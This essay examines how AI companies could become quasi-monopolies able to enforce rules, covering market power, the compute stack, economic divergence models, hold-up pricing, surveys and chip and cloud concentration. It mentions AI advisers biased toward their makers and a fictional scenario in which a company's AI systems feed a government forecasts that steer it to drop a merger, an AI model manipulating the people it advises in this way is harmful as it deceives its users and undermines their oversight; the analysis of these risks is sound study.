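# AI companies as quasi-monopolies: how control of advanced AI could become power to enforce rules, and what competition law can do

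## What is a quasi-monopoly that enforces its own rules?

A monopoly is a market in which one firm supplies everyone. Pure monopolies are rare, so economists mostly use the broader concept of market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing enough customers to make the change unprofitable. A corner shop has almost no market power because its customers can walk to the next street, while a town's only water company has a great deal. A quasi-monopoly has competitors, but its market power is closer to the water company's because its customers have no workable alternative. The competitors' products may not be good enough for the job, or switching may take too long, for example two years when the customer has only two weeks.

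With AI, the worry goes beyond prices. A company or government that controls the most capable systems could supply services that banks, hospitals, ministries and armies cannot do without. It could then write rules for the people who depend on it and punish those who disobey. All suppliers set terms of service and stop serving customers who do not pay, but this power is different when customers cannot leave and no court or regulator can make the supplier back down.

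AI reaches its users through layers of suppliers, called the stack. The bottom layer is chips, from designers such as Nvidia. Data centres and cloud services, such as Amazon's, house the chips and rent out compute, the computing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. The next layer is the models, from developers such as OpenAI, and the top layer is the applications people use, such as Replit's coding tools. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A quasi-monopoly could form at any layer and affect the layers above it. For example, a cloud company that refuses compute to a model developer also stops the applications that run on that developer's models. The cloud layer is already concentrated, as Stead and Hobbs estimate in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together account for more than two-thirds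 of the world's AI compute.

### Four links, each of which can fail

The threat develops in four steps. Someone gains a lead in AI, and the lead becomes lasting control of services that other people need. That control gives its holder the power to set terms, and setting the terms brings the means to enforce them.

An AI company can lose its lead if competitors hire away its staff, copy its methods, or publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so the maker cannot withdraw them. One reason to expect a lead to last is a possible intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up research further. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar treats this loop as a real possibility but allows that it may never start, or may end soon enough for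 other companies to catch up.

A technical lead also does not have to turn into control of services, since customers may be content with the second-best model at a tenth of the price. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how dependence on AI could still grow gradually. Taking part in society has slowly come to require an internet connection, a phone number or a smartphone. It may come to require AI systems too, which people would reach through connections that a handful of corporations own and can close.

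The owner of such a service would have a lot of bargaining power. Stead and Hobbs think it might dictate terms to governments and whole industries, and resist attempts to govern it. But governments have bargaining power too, because they write the law, grant the permits for data centres, and are large customers. The company would also need a way to enforce its terms. A company has no police force, its staff can refuse orders, and a state can send officers to its data centres.

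Each link depends on the ones before it, so the probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities for each link. If every link has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chain holds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% per link the figure is 41%. Nobody knows the true values, but the arithmetic explains why strong evidence for one link, such as a firm's huge market share, does not establish the conclusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise calls for a separate argument for each step of a catastrophe scenario. It adds that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that path, but one still has to check for ways round it. An obvious way round in this case is through a state, which already has courts, police and an army, so it can start with the means of enforcement and acquire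 the AI afterwards.

### Means of enforcement, and who might use them

The easiest way for an AI supplier to enforce its rules is to deny access. It can withdraw the service, limit it or secretly degrade it to punish or steer a user. Secret degradation is the worst of these because a customer who gets slightly worse answers may never find out, and so can't complain. Open withdrawal has a recent, partial precedent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that suspended access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the developer Anthropic. The directive didn't punish anyone for breaking a supplier's rule, but it shows that an authority can withdraw a frontier model from people by nationality.

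A supplier can use surveillance to find out whom to punish, though surveillance alone hurts nobody. An AI company is well placed to do this because users enter their plans, code and correspondence into its service every day. A company can also use the force of the state by suing, and bailiffs will collect if it wins, but the judge may rule for the other side. The company's own force, whether hired guards or automated weapons, would escape that check. Such force is also much the hardest of these means to obtain, and whether AI could make it easier is the central question in the writing on AI-enabled coups.

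A leading AI company lacks the lawful force that most governments have, and most governments lack its technology. Together they have everything the chain requires, so the combination deserves at least as much attention as either party alone. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile includes a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex AI wins three of nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, economic models from the council's own systems predict collapse, and the proposal is dropped. The scenario is not evidence, but it illustrates how a supplier may get obedience by shaping what its customer believes, without using force or threatening to cut off service.

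### The idea in the literature

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is an early account of how both states and corporations could use AI to entrench their power. It argues that AI needs data centres, computing power and large amounts of data, which few actors have. Those few could combine persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons to lock in their control, perhaps permanently. Earlier totalitarian governments had to enlist millions of citizens as functionaries, but AI would let a far smaller group monitor and control the population. Decent motives could lead to the same outcome if a government afraid of AI-assisted terrorism kept powerful systems in the hands of a trusted minority and monitored everyone else. The paper describes corporations that lobby, manipulate customers into spending more and drown out citizens' voices, but its detailed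 account of coercion concerns the state.

Hadshar later describes three routes to extreme concentration of power. The first is a power grab, in which a small group uses AI to seize an existing institution, such as a government, without the many human helpers this used to require. The second is economic and slower. An actor becomes so rich that it can sway institutions or ignore them. For example, if AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, that government would lose its financial reason to keep ordinary citizens healthy and productive. The third is interference with what people can know, through secrecy, the speed of change, AI advisers biased towards their makers, and personalised persuasion. These routes reinforce one another because wealth brings political influence, control of institutions brings more wealth, and a confused public does not resist either.

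A quasi-monopoly would gain power primarily through economic means, and even the largest companies are far from dominating the world economy. When Hadshar wrote, Walmart had the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion a year, or around 0.6% of world output. Her 80,000 Hours profile also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may turn out less powerful than its makers expect, existing regulation may be enough, and the people who hold power today, including voters and journalists, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

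She also has in mind something more extreme than a supplier that enforces its rules, namely a few people who make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs use similar criteria: AI must let a small group acquire power, the group must use it to disempower most people severely, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that bullied its customers for ten years and then lost its market would not meet these criteria, though it would still have done a good deal of harm. This lesser case is surely more likely, since any route to permanent domination through control of AI services has to pass through it.

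In all of this the AI does what its owner wants. The better-known fear is of systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat separately as "rogue AIs". Research that makes AI more obedient helps against rogue systems but does nothing, on its own, about an owner who gives bad orders. It might even make such orders more likely. Hadshar suggests that people who want power may hesitate to use AI that could turn against them, and reliable AI would end that hesitation. She does not think the two risks are fully separate, since many scenarios would mix human and machine power, and some measures, such as audits of a model's actual goals, work against both.

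A smaller disagreement concerns intent. Hendrycks and colleagues class concentration of power as malicious use, something people do on purpose. Grey and Segerie class it as systemic, an effect of how AI becomes part of society that no single actor has to plan. Both seem right for a quasi-monopoly, but at different stages. Customers can become dependent on the company without anyone intending it, but someone always has to decide to cut off a customer who disobeys.

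### How seriously experts and the public take it

Surveys have covered parts of the chain. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to covering monopoly. It reports an October 2023 survey in which 120 machine-learning researchers and 400 registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. One scenario was that advanced AI would, within a decade or two, lead to monopolies or to concentration of power in a few companies with extreme influence on markets, the economy or the government. Across the 18 scenarios, voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than researchers did. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than the other classes of risk, including the economic class that contains monopoly, but much worse if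 they happened. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of researchers wanted the companies themselves to manage the risks. The survey team had emailed 8,000 researchers, and the small fraction who answered may not be typical.

Another survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covers how states could use AI for control. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% did so for AI worsening inequality by favouring certain individuals. These answers do not show how likely respondents thought the scenarios were.

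A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), separates the two. It used a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers, with 272 participants and three rounds between September and November 2025. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, power centralisation scored 3.47, just below the highest score of 3.49. Experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% (confidence interval 12% to 25%) if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 11% if they take pragmatic precautions. When asked to choose their three greatest concerns from a list of 24, 23.5% of the panel included power centralisation, compared with the 12.5% expected from random picks.

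The 18% should be interpreted cautiously because Saeri and colleagues defined the risk broadly enough to include unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as "catastrophic". A supplier that overcharged the world by slightly more than $20 billion a year for five years would meet that definition without enforcing any rules. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward.

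AI researchers in general seem much less worried. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Power concentration came up in 3.9% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, the most common worry, and 3% for existential risk. An open question that asks for only one worry spreads answers across dozens of topics, so a low share is compatible with wide concern. Still, very few respondents named power concentration as their main worry, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

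Foreign-policy specialists pay more attention to it, perhaps because they study power. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report on a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Three-quarters of respondents expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035, and almost 70% expect frontier AI labs to be the most powerful of those actors. They split on the first link in the chain, with 46% expecting the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about authoritarian government in May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have turned authoritarian by 2040. When rapid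 progress is not assumed, the median forecast is for little change.

Ordinary Americans find the corporate version easier to believe. In a July 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2025), 59% said AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. Big majorities in a CBS News poll said a top reason AI companies encourage people to use AI is to gain more power for themselves. Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI as a future threat to humans, though 73% had some concern about human survival. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported in July on a YouGov survey of around 1,200 adults, in which 71% agreed with the headline and 68% supported using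 existing antitrust law against tech companies, with 3% opposed. The poll came from the Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller technology firms, which has an interest in that answer. Its questions were about tech companies in general, so they measure distrust of size more than fear of AI specifically.

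## Can a lead in AI become lasting control of whole markets?

Technological leads usually fade, and after some years the pioneer is one supplier among several. Economists have described six forces that could make AI an exception: high fixed costs, learning from deployment, reinvested profit, AI that speeds up AI research, buying suppliers and customers, and hold-up, in which a supplier raises its prices or changes its terms after a customer has reorganised around that supplier. A lead will last only if these forces strengthen it faster than rivals can imitate the leader, and imitation in AI has often been quick.

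### The cost of a frontier model

A developer pays a large sum to train a model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each use, and very little for each answer it produces. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that these costs favour large companies. Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, took an estimated $130 million of compute to train in 2023. A company with 100 million customers could recover that sum at $1.30 each, while a competitor with one million customers would need $130 from each. The same model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a developer that serves many industries doesn't have to pay for training again in each one.

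The price of entry has also risen fast. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years, and they projected by simple extrapolation that models would cost trillions of dollars by the end of the decade. Newcomers may also have more trouble getting data. About 79% of American news sites were already blocking the programs that OpenAI uses to collect text, so a developer that starts late may have to pay for material that earlier ones took for free. Skilled researchers also prefer employers with plenty of compute.

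Yet Korinek and Vipra also document that all this gave the leader little protection at the time. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and several of them had released open-weight models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

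High fixed costs kept some companies out of the market, but OpenAI still faced rivals that could pay them. This competition may not last. Prices that cover only running costs do not pay for training, so investors have to fund it in the hope of later profits. If they lose patience, the companies with the least revenue will drop out first.

### How a lead can feed itself

Fixed costs can keep a rival out, but the leader's advantage grows only if being ahead helps it get further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, presents a mathematical model of this feedback. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which could be countries or groups of countries. It does not include firms, so its results apply to companies only by analogy. Sytsma assumes that both economies have artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined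 here as AI that can do any work a human can.

The model tracks three main gaps between the two economies: how good their AI is (the technology gap), how widely they use it (the deployment gap), and how much computing capacity they have to run it (the hardware gap). These gaps, together with investment in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, determine the gap in income. Sytsma measures all gaps in logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

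The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the technology and deployment gaps:

Yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

Here β (beta) measures how much an economy's AI improves from the data and experience it collects by using AI widely. ρ (rho) measures the reverse effect, since better AI is worth using in more places. λx and λz (lambda) describe how the gaps in technology and in use change on their own. A negative lambda means that the gap shrinks, because the follower copies the leader's technology or catches up in using it. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years when nothing else affects it. The model represents an intelligence explosion as a positive λx, which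 means that better AI speeds up the leader's AI research enough to widen the gap.

When both lambdas are negative, the lead still grows if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. To see why, suppose the technology gap stays at 1. The deployment gap then rises until the amount that better technology adds each year, ρ, equals the amount that catch-up removes. This happens when the deployment gap reaches ρ ÷ |λz|. Through learning, a deployment gap of that size adds β × ρ ÷ |λz| to the technology gap each year, while imitation removes |λx|. The technology gap widens if learning adds more than imitation removes, and multiplying both amounts by |λz| gives the condition.

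Sytsma gives illustrative values for several possible futures. In the "flywheel" future, AI improves greatly with use. In the "scaling wall" future, developers can no longer turn a lead into much better AI.

| | Flywheel | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from deployment (β) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Effect of better AI on deployment (ρ) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Technology gap by itself (λx) | −0.2 | −0.25 |
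| Deployment gap by itself (λz) | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| β × ρ | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| λx × λz | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Result | Gap widens | Gap closes |

The flywheel case matters because it contains no intelligence explosion. The follower copies fast enough that copying alone would halve the technology gap in three and a half years, but it still falls further behind. However, the case depends on values of β and ρ near the top of the range Sytsma considers, and he says nobody has any data to estimate either one.

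In the model, scarce computing capacity slows the leader down, because an economy can use only as much AI as its hardware can run. But the leader is also richer and can reinvest its extra income in more data centres. Sytsma calls the strength of this effect μ (mu), and the rate at which a hardware gap shrinks by itself λh. With scarce hardware and quick investment, the lead grows if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ).

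His "stable gap" case shows how much hardware scarcity can matter. With plentiful hardware, the economies would diverge, because β × ρ is 0.08 and λx × λz is only 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the two products are 0.01 and 0.015, so the gap closes. But solving the equations for these values shows that the gap eventually halves only about once every 30 years, so anyone who depended on the leader would do so for most of their working life.

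The argument from reinvestment is weaker for companies in one respect. A poor country has to finance most of its investment from its own income, whereas a trailing company can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, as xAI did. But a company that falls behind can also go bankrupt or sell itself to the leader, which countries rarely do.

### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the economies converged in 20% to 24% of runs, and in 39% to 62% the leader had at least a hundred times the follower's income by year 20. Such a leader would spend at least ten times the follower's entire income on hardware each year if it invested a tenth of its own. The remaining runs diverged too, but so slowly that the leader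 was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. A flywheel tends to run out of hardware as deployment grows, and then needs reinvestment to continue. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, and the others generally took longer.

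These percentages are shares of the values Sytsma chose to sample, not probabilities, and his choices affect them greatly. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and that range alone produced an intelligence explosion in about 62% of runs. A range from −0.50 to 0.50 would have produced one in 50%. Without an explosion, λx × λz can be at most 0.108, while average values of β and ρ, at 0.5 each, multiply to 0.25. So with plentiful hardware, a typical draw makes the lead grow.

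On these ranges, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had an explosion, and 1,942 of those, or nearly 80%, ended in a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, 82 ended in such a gap, or about 5%. In the model, extreme dominance therefore depends mostly on whether AI research can become self-reinforcing and, if it can, on how much of the benefit stays with the leader.

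Sytsma had to guess at that. He starts from estimates that AI software gets about four times better each year, a rate of about 1.4 in natural logarithms. He supposes that automated research would quadruple this rate, adding 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after imitation and leaks. The result is 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5, the top of his range for λx. If the leader kept only a tenth, the result would be 0.21. The calculation reduces the whole dispute about imitation to that one fraction, for which he has no direct evidence.

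He also tested whether a follower could still avoid a hundredfold gap after the leader had become five times richer. The most effective policy combined tight controls on the leader's access to advanced chips with slowing its construction of new hardware. In its strong form, this policy prevented the gap in 11.5% of cases with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of those without one, though the second figure comes from only about 80 runs. A milder policy, which limited the leader's sales to other countries and the spread of its technology, prevented the gap in 0.8% and 19.3% of cases respectively. Acting earlier worked better, especially in cases with an explosion.

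The model probably overstates how far a gap could grow, because it keeps the speed of imitation constant. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, and Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger with distance, some gaps that grow forever in the model would instead be very large but limited. He also leaves out alliances and most political responses. He uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, and says this does not mean the leader can compel anyone by force. Whether wealth turns into political or military power depends on institutions, deterrence and choices outside the model.

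### Could one country or company outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay its author calls speculative, examines whether a country's lead could grow until it produced almost everything in the world, without attacking anybody. Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so a country eight times larger than another stays eight times larger if both grow at the same rate. After AGI, a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth could keep accelerating.

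Forethought represents this with the formula Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t), where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. After 40 years they have grown to 10 and 1.7, and after 49 years to 100 and 2, so the larger economy's lead has grown from twofold to about fiftyfold even though both follow the same formula. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

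Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded with one another, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's weight in the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70% of world output. The United States would also have to do without foreign goods, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, or use its strong position to bargain for them.

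Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead in AI could become lasting control. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors who can buy a company's products can also copy them, by training a model on another model's outputs or taking a robot apart to see how it works.

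Ordinary business would spread the technology even if no one copied it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to foreign manufacturers, such as German ones, who would then build the new robots in their own countries. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid sales that its companies wanted to make, and accept lower income in the meantime. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block imitation. It thinks the most likely version is a group of allies that extends today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries.

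A company can coordinate its own actions better than a country can, and it can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, so imitation may be less of a problem. But it owns very little of the physical world. The essay supposes that a company gains a monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company had nine months before a competitor matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month, to $512 trillion, to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI is one doubling a year. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. In a later note, the author says faster doubling now seems more plausible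 to him because a company would probably have AI well beyond AGI by then. The government would also have to allow this industrial growth despite its obvious military value. Forethought calls this outcome plausible but unlikely.

A company could become a quasi-monopoly with far less, even 1% of the world's capital, so the risk of a quasi-monopoly depends little on how hard it is to outgrow the world. The story's opening assumption that one company could monopolise frontier AI for months or years is more relevant. Forethought suggests that a company might do this by automating research first and then buying up most of the world's AI compute, or by lobbying for favourable rules and sabotaging its competitors.

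### Buying suppliers and customers

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the state a larger role. He describes a tail risk, a disastrous outcome that he does not consider the most likely. In his scenario, governments exempt developers from rules on land, energy, copyright and privacy because they want economic growth and fear that a rival power will get ahead in AI. They then help finance the developers, favour a few of them, and protect their secrets like military ones. The companies and the state end up in a partnership that he calls the "AI complex".

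Government backing would let these companies raise money more cheaply than other businesses. They could use that money to buy land, energy suppliers, chip manufacturers and the firms that turn AI models into products. Many owners would want to sell to them or join them, because their firms would then face lighter regulation and have state protection. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole", in which the companies gradually buy a large part of the world economy, perhaps without much political opposition.

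There are small signs of such expansion. Amazon has bought a nuclear-powered data centre, and Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from a company that hopes to deliver fusion power by 2028. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's study, adds that developers have growing incentives to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. But any company with huge electricity bills could be expected to make deals like Amazon's and Microsoft's. Owning a power station gives a company power over its competitors only if they cannot buy electricity elsewhere or build a station of their own. The same is true of data centres and, over a longer period, of chip factories. Such expansion would therefore give a company lasting control only if these inputs stayed scarce or a government prevented others from building them.

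### Hold-up and the price of dependence

Carvalho's other route to concentration is hold-up, which lets an AI company take other firms' profits without buying them. Imagine an accounting firm that spends $10 million a year on staff and switches to an AI service that costs $4 million. Before the switch, it would have refused to pay more than $10 million. Once it has dismissed its staff, going back would add, say, $3 million for recruitment and training, so the supplier could charge almost $13 million for the first year without losing the firm. Carvalho thinks accounting, clerical work, customer support, marketing and consulting would be the first industries at risk, because they do a lot of repetitive mental work.

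Competition limits what a supplier can charge. If another developer offers an equally good service for $4 million and switching costs $500,000, the current supplier can charge no more than $4.5 million. Carvalho recognises this, and his scenario requires the leading developers to act together, so that customers can choose only between high prices and inferior models. He thinks they could do so fairly easily if governments limited their number and exempted them from parts of competition law. A customer that sees the danger in time can also protect itself by signing a long contract, keeping some of its staff, or using two suppliers from the start. But these precautions cost money, so until the supplier raises its price, a firm that skips them will look more efficient than its competitors.

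Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, use a theoretical model to work out what a foreign monopolist would charge for AI in a country that imports it. The monopolist can charge each firm an access fee, like a subscription, and a usage fee for each unit the firm produces. The firms' only alternative is to go back to human workers, so the monopolist typically sets its fees as high as it can while firms still prefer AI.

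The most the monopolist can charge for usage depends on its access fee. Suppose a product costs $100 to make without AI, and a firm using AI still needs $20 of skilled labour. With no access fee, the monopolist can charge the firm up to $80 for usage. If the monopolist also charges an access fee as large as all the firm's other fixed costs, that maximum falls to about $51, assuming buyers switch fairly readily between products and wages stay the same. If a regulator capped only the usage fee at $51, the monopolist could still recover money through the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government has to control both fees, because a high usage fee makes products more expensive, a high access fee leaves room for fewer firms and less variety, and both send money out of the country.

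In this model, workers can lose first when AI replaces them and pushes down their wages, and again when the monopolist raises its fees and makes goods more expensive. Firms that have already automated do not rehire workers just because AI costs slightly more. But lower wages also limit how much the monopolist can charge, because they make human labour cheaper, giving firms a better alternative to AI.

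But that alternative can disappear. If a country stops doing a kind of work for long enough, it loses the skills, experienced organisations and local suppliers, which may be expensive to rebuild. Athey and Scott Morton warn that the country then depends more on the foreign supplier and has less bargaining power. This seems the most realistic way for a lead in AI to become lasting control, because it requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a conspiracy. The supplier only has to stay ahead until its customers have lost the ability to manage without it. In the meantime, open models and companies that quickly copy the leader would limit its prices, and the paper cites DeepSeek as evidence that such copying is hard to prevent.

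### If AI turns out to be cheap

Carvalho also considers a future in which leading developers have no protection from competition. He wrote just after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 matched the leading American models of the time with less compute and energy than experts had thought necessary. If small organisations could run AGI on their own computers, no developer could exploit its customers' dependence or threaten to cut them off, and every country could afford its own system.

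He doubts this future is assured. The most advanced AI may still need enormous amounts of compute, either to train it or to run it on difficult problems. DeepSeek's methods might also work best for whoever has the most compute, in which case the leaders would copy them and pull ahead again. And governments might restrict powerful models for fear of new weapons, which would legally shield approved developers from competition.

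Even if models became cheap, control could move to the applications built on them. In the late 1990s, investors expected makers of internet equipment, such as Cisco, to profit most from the internet. Google, Facebook and Amazon did instead, because they owned the services users became attached to. With AI agents, an application company with a slight advantage could grow even faster, since it would not have to hire and train thousands of people first. Carvalho expects this kind of concentration to be milder than a monopoly on the models, but still to bring considerable political influence.

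Cheap AI could also help small firms compete with large ones. A model in an unfinished working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (Firooz, 2026) predicts that industries that use AI will probably become less concentrated if adoption rises from its current level, as new and smaller firms take market share from established ones. This prediction is about AI companies' customers, not the AI companies themselves. More competition among accountants, for instance, would not give them a second supplier of AI, and many small accounting firms would probably have less bargaining power with a dominant developer than a few large firms would.

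## How concentrated is the AI industry today?

Concentration varies a lot between the layers of the AI industry. One company sells most AI chips, another manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but at least four developers offer models of similar quality.

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms give 1,000, and a pure monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with an 83% share contributes 6,889 by itself. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

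The index does not measure how easily customers could find another supplier. A village with two bakeries scores at least 5,000, but if anyone can open a third within a month, neither bakery can charge much for bread.

### Chips

Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. This is plausible given Nvidia's accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's data-centre division had quarterly sales of $75.2 billion, including $14.8 billion for the networking equipment that connects chips. Nearly all of the remaining $60 billion or so was for chips and the servers that contain them. If that was 83% of the market, Nvidia's rivals together sold only about $12 billion.

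Nvidia's share of computing power is lower, at about three-fifths according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Part of the difference may come from prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from an American research group, values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but Google's at what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their production. If Nvidia sells 60 chips for $40,000 each and Google obtains 40 equally powerful chips for $15,000 each, Nvidia has 60% of the computing power but 80% of the sales by value. Even a 60% share contributes 3,600 to the index, twice the American threshold.

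Nvidia's prices are also evidence of market power. In the quarter to 26 April, NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 74.9%, so production costs were about $25 of every $100 in sales. The company pays for its research out of the rest, but in a competitive market, rivals would normally undercut a supplier that charged four times its production cost.

Nvidia's largest customers are trying to replace its chips with their own. These customers, the biggest data-centre owners, bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre division sold in its latest quarter, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). Smaller cloud companies and AI developers bought the other $47.5 billion. They make no competing chips and rely on Nvidia's financial support, and Tunguz, a venture capitalist, writes that Nvidia has been tightening their financing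 terms. Nvidia therefore has much more power over a small cloud company than over Google, which already gets most of its computing capacity from its own chips.

Nvidia and Google design chips but do not manufacture them. Stead and Hobbs estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, which would contribute 8,100 to the index. This estimate covers all advanced chips, so TSMC's share of AI chips could be somewhat different. Competition between chip designers does little to weaken TSMC, because a customer that switches from Nvidia to its main rival, Google, still depends on TSMC's factories. Epoch AI explains that Broadcom places Google's manufacturing orders with TSMC.

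### Data centres and cloud

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, though this leaves out smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

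Epoch also estimates that Microsoft has about 17%, Amazon 12%, Meta 11% and Oracle 5%. That puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about 55% together, so Stead and Hobbs's figure of "over two-thirds" for these three looks too high. The five companies contribute only about 1,230 to the index. If the remaining 29% is spread over many small owners, the concentration of compute ownership is well below the American threshold.

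But a customer can only rent compute that its owner is willing to rent out. Meta has no cloud business, and Google uses about half of its AI compute itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Anthropic therefore depends on Google, which sells competing models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also agreed to pay xAI, another competitor, up to $15 billion a year for its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. So far, these owners have chosen to earn rent from a competitor rather than deny it compute.

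The leading developers also use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that select what people see on Instagram.

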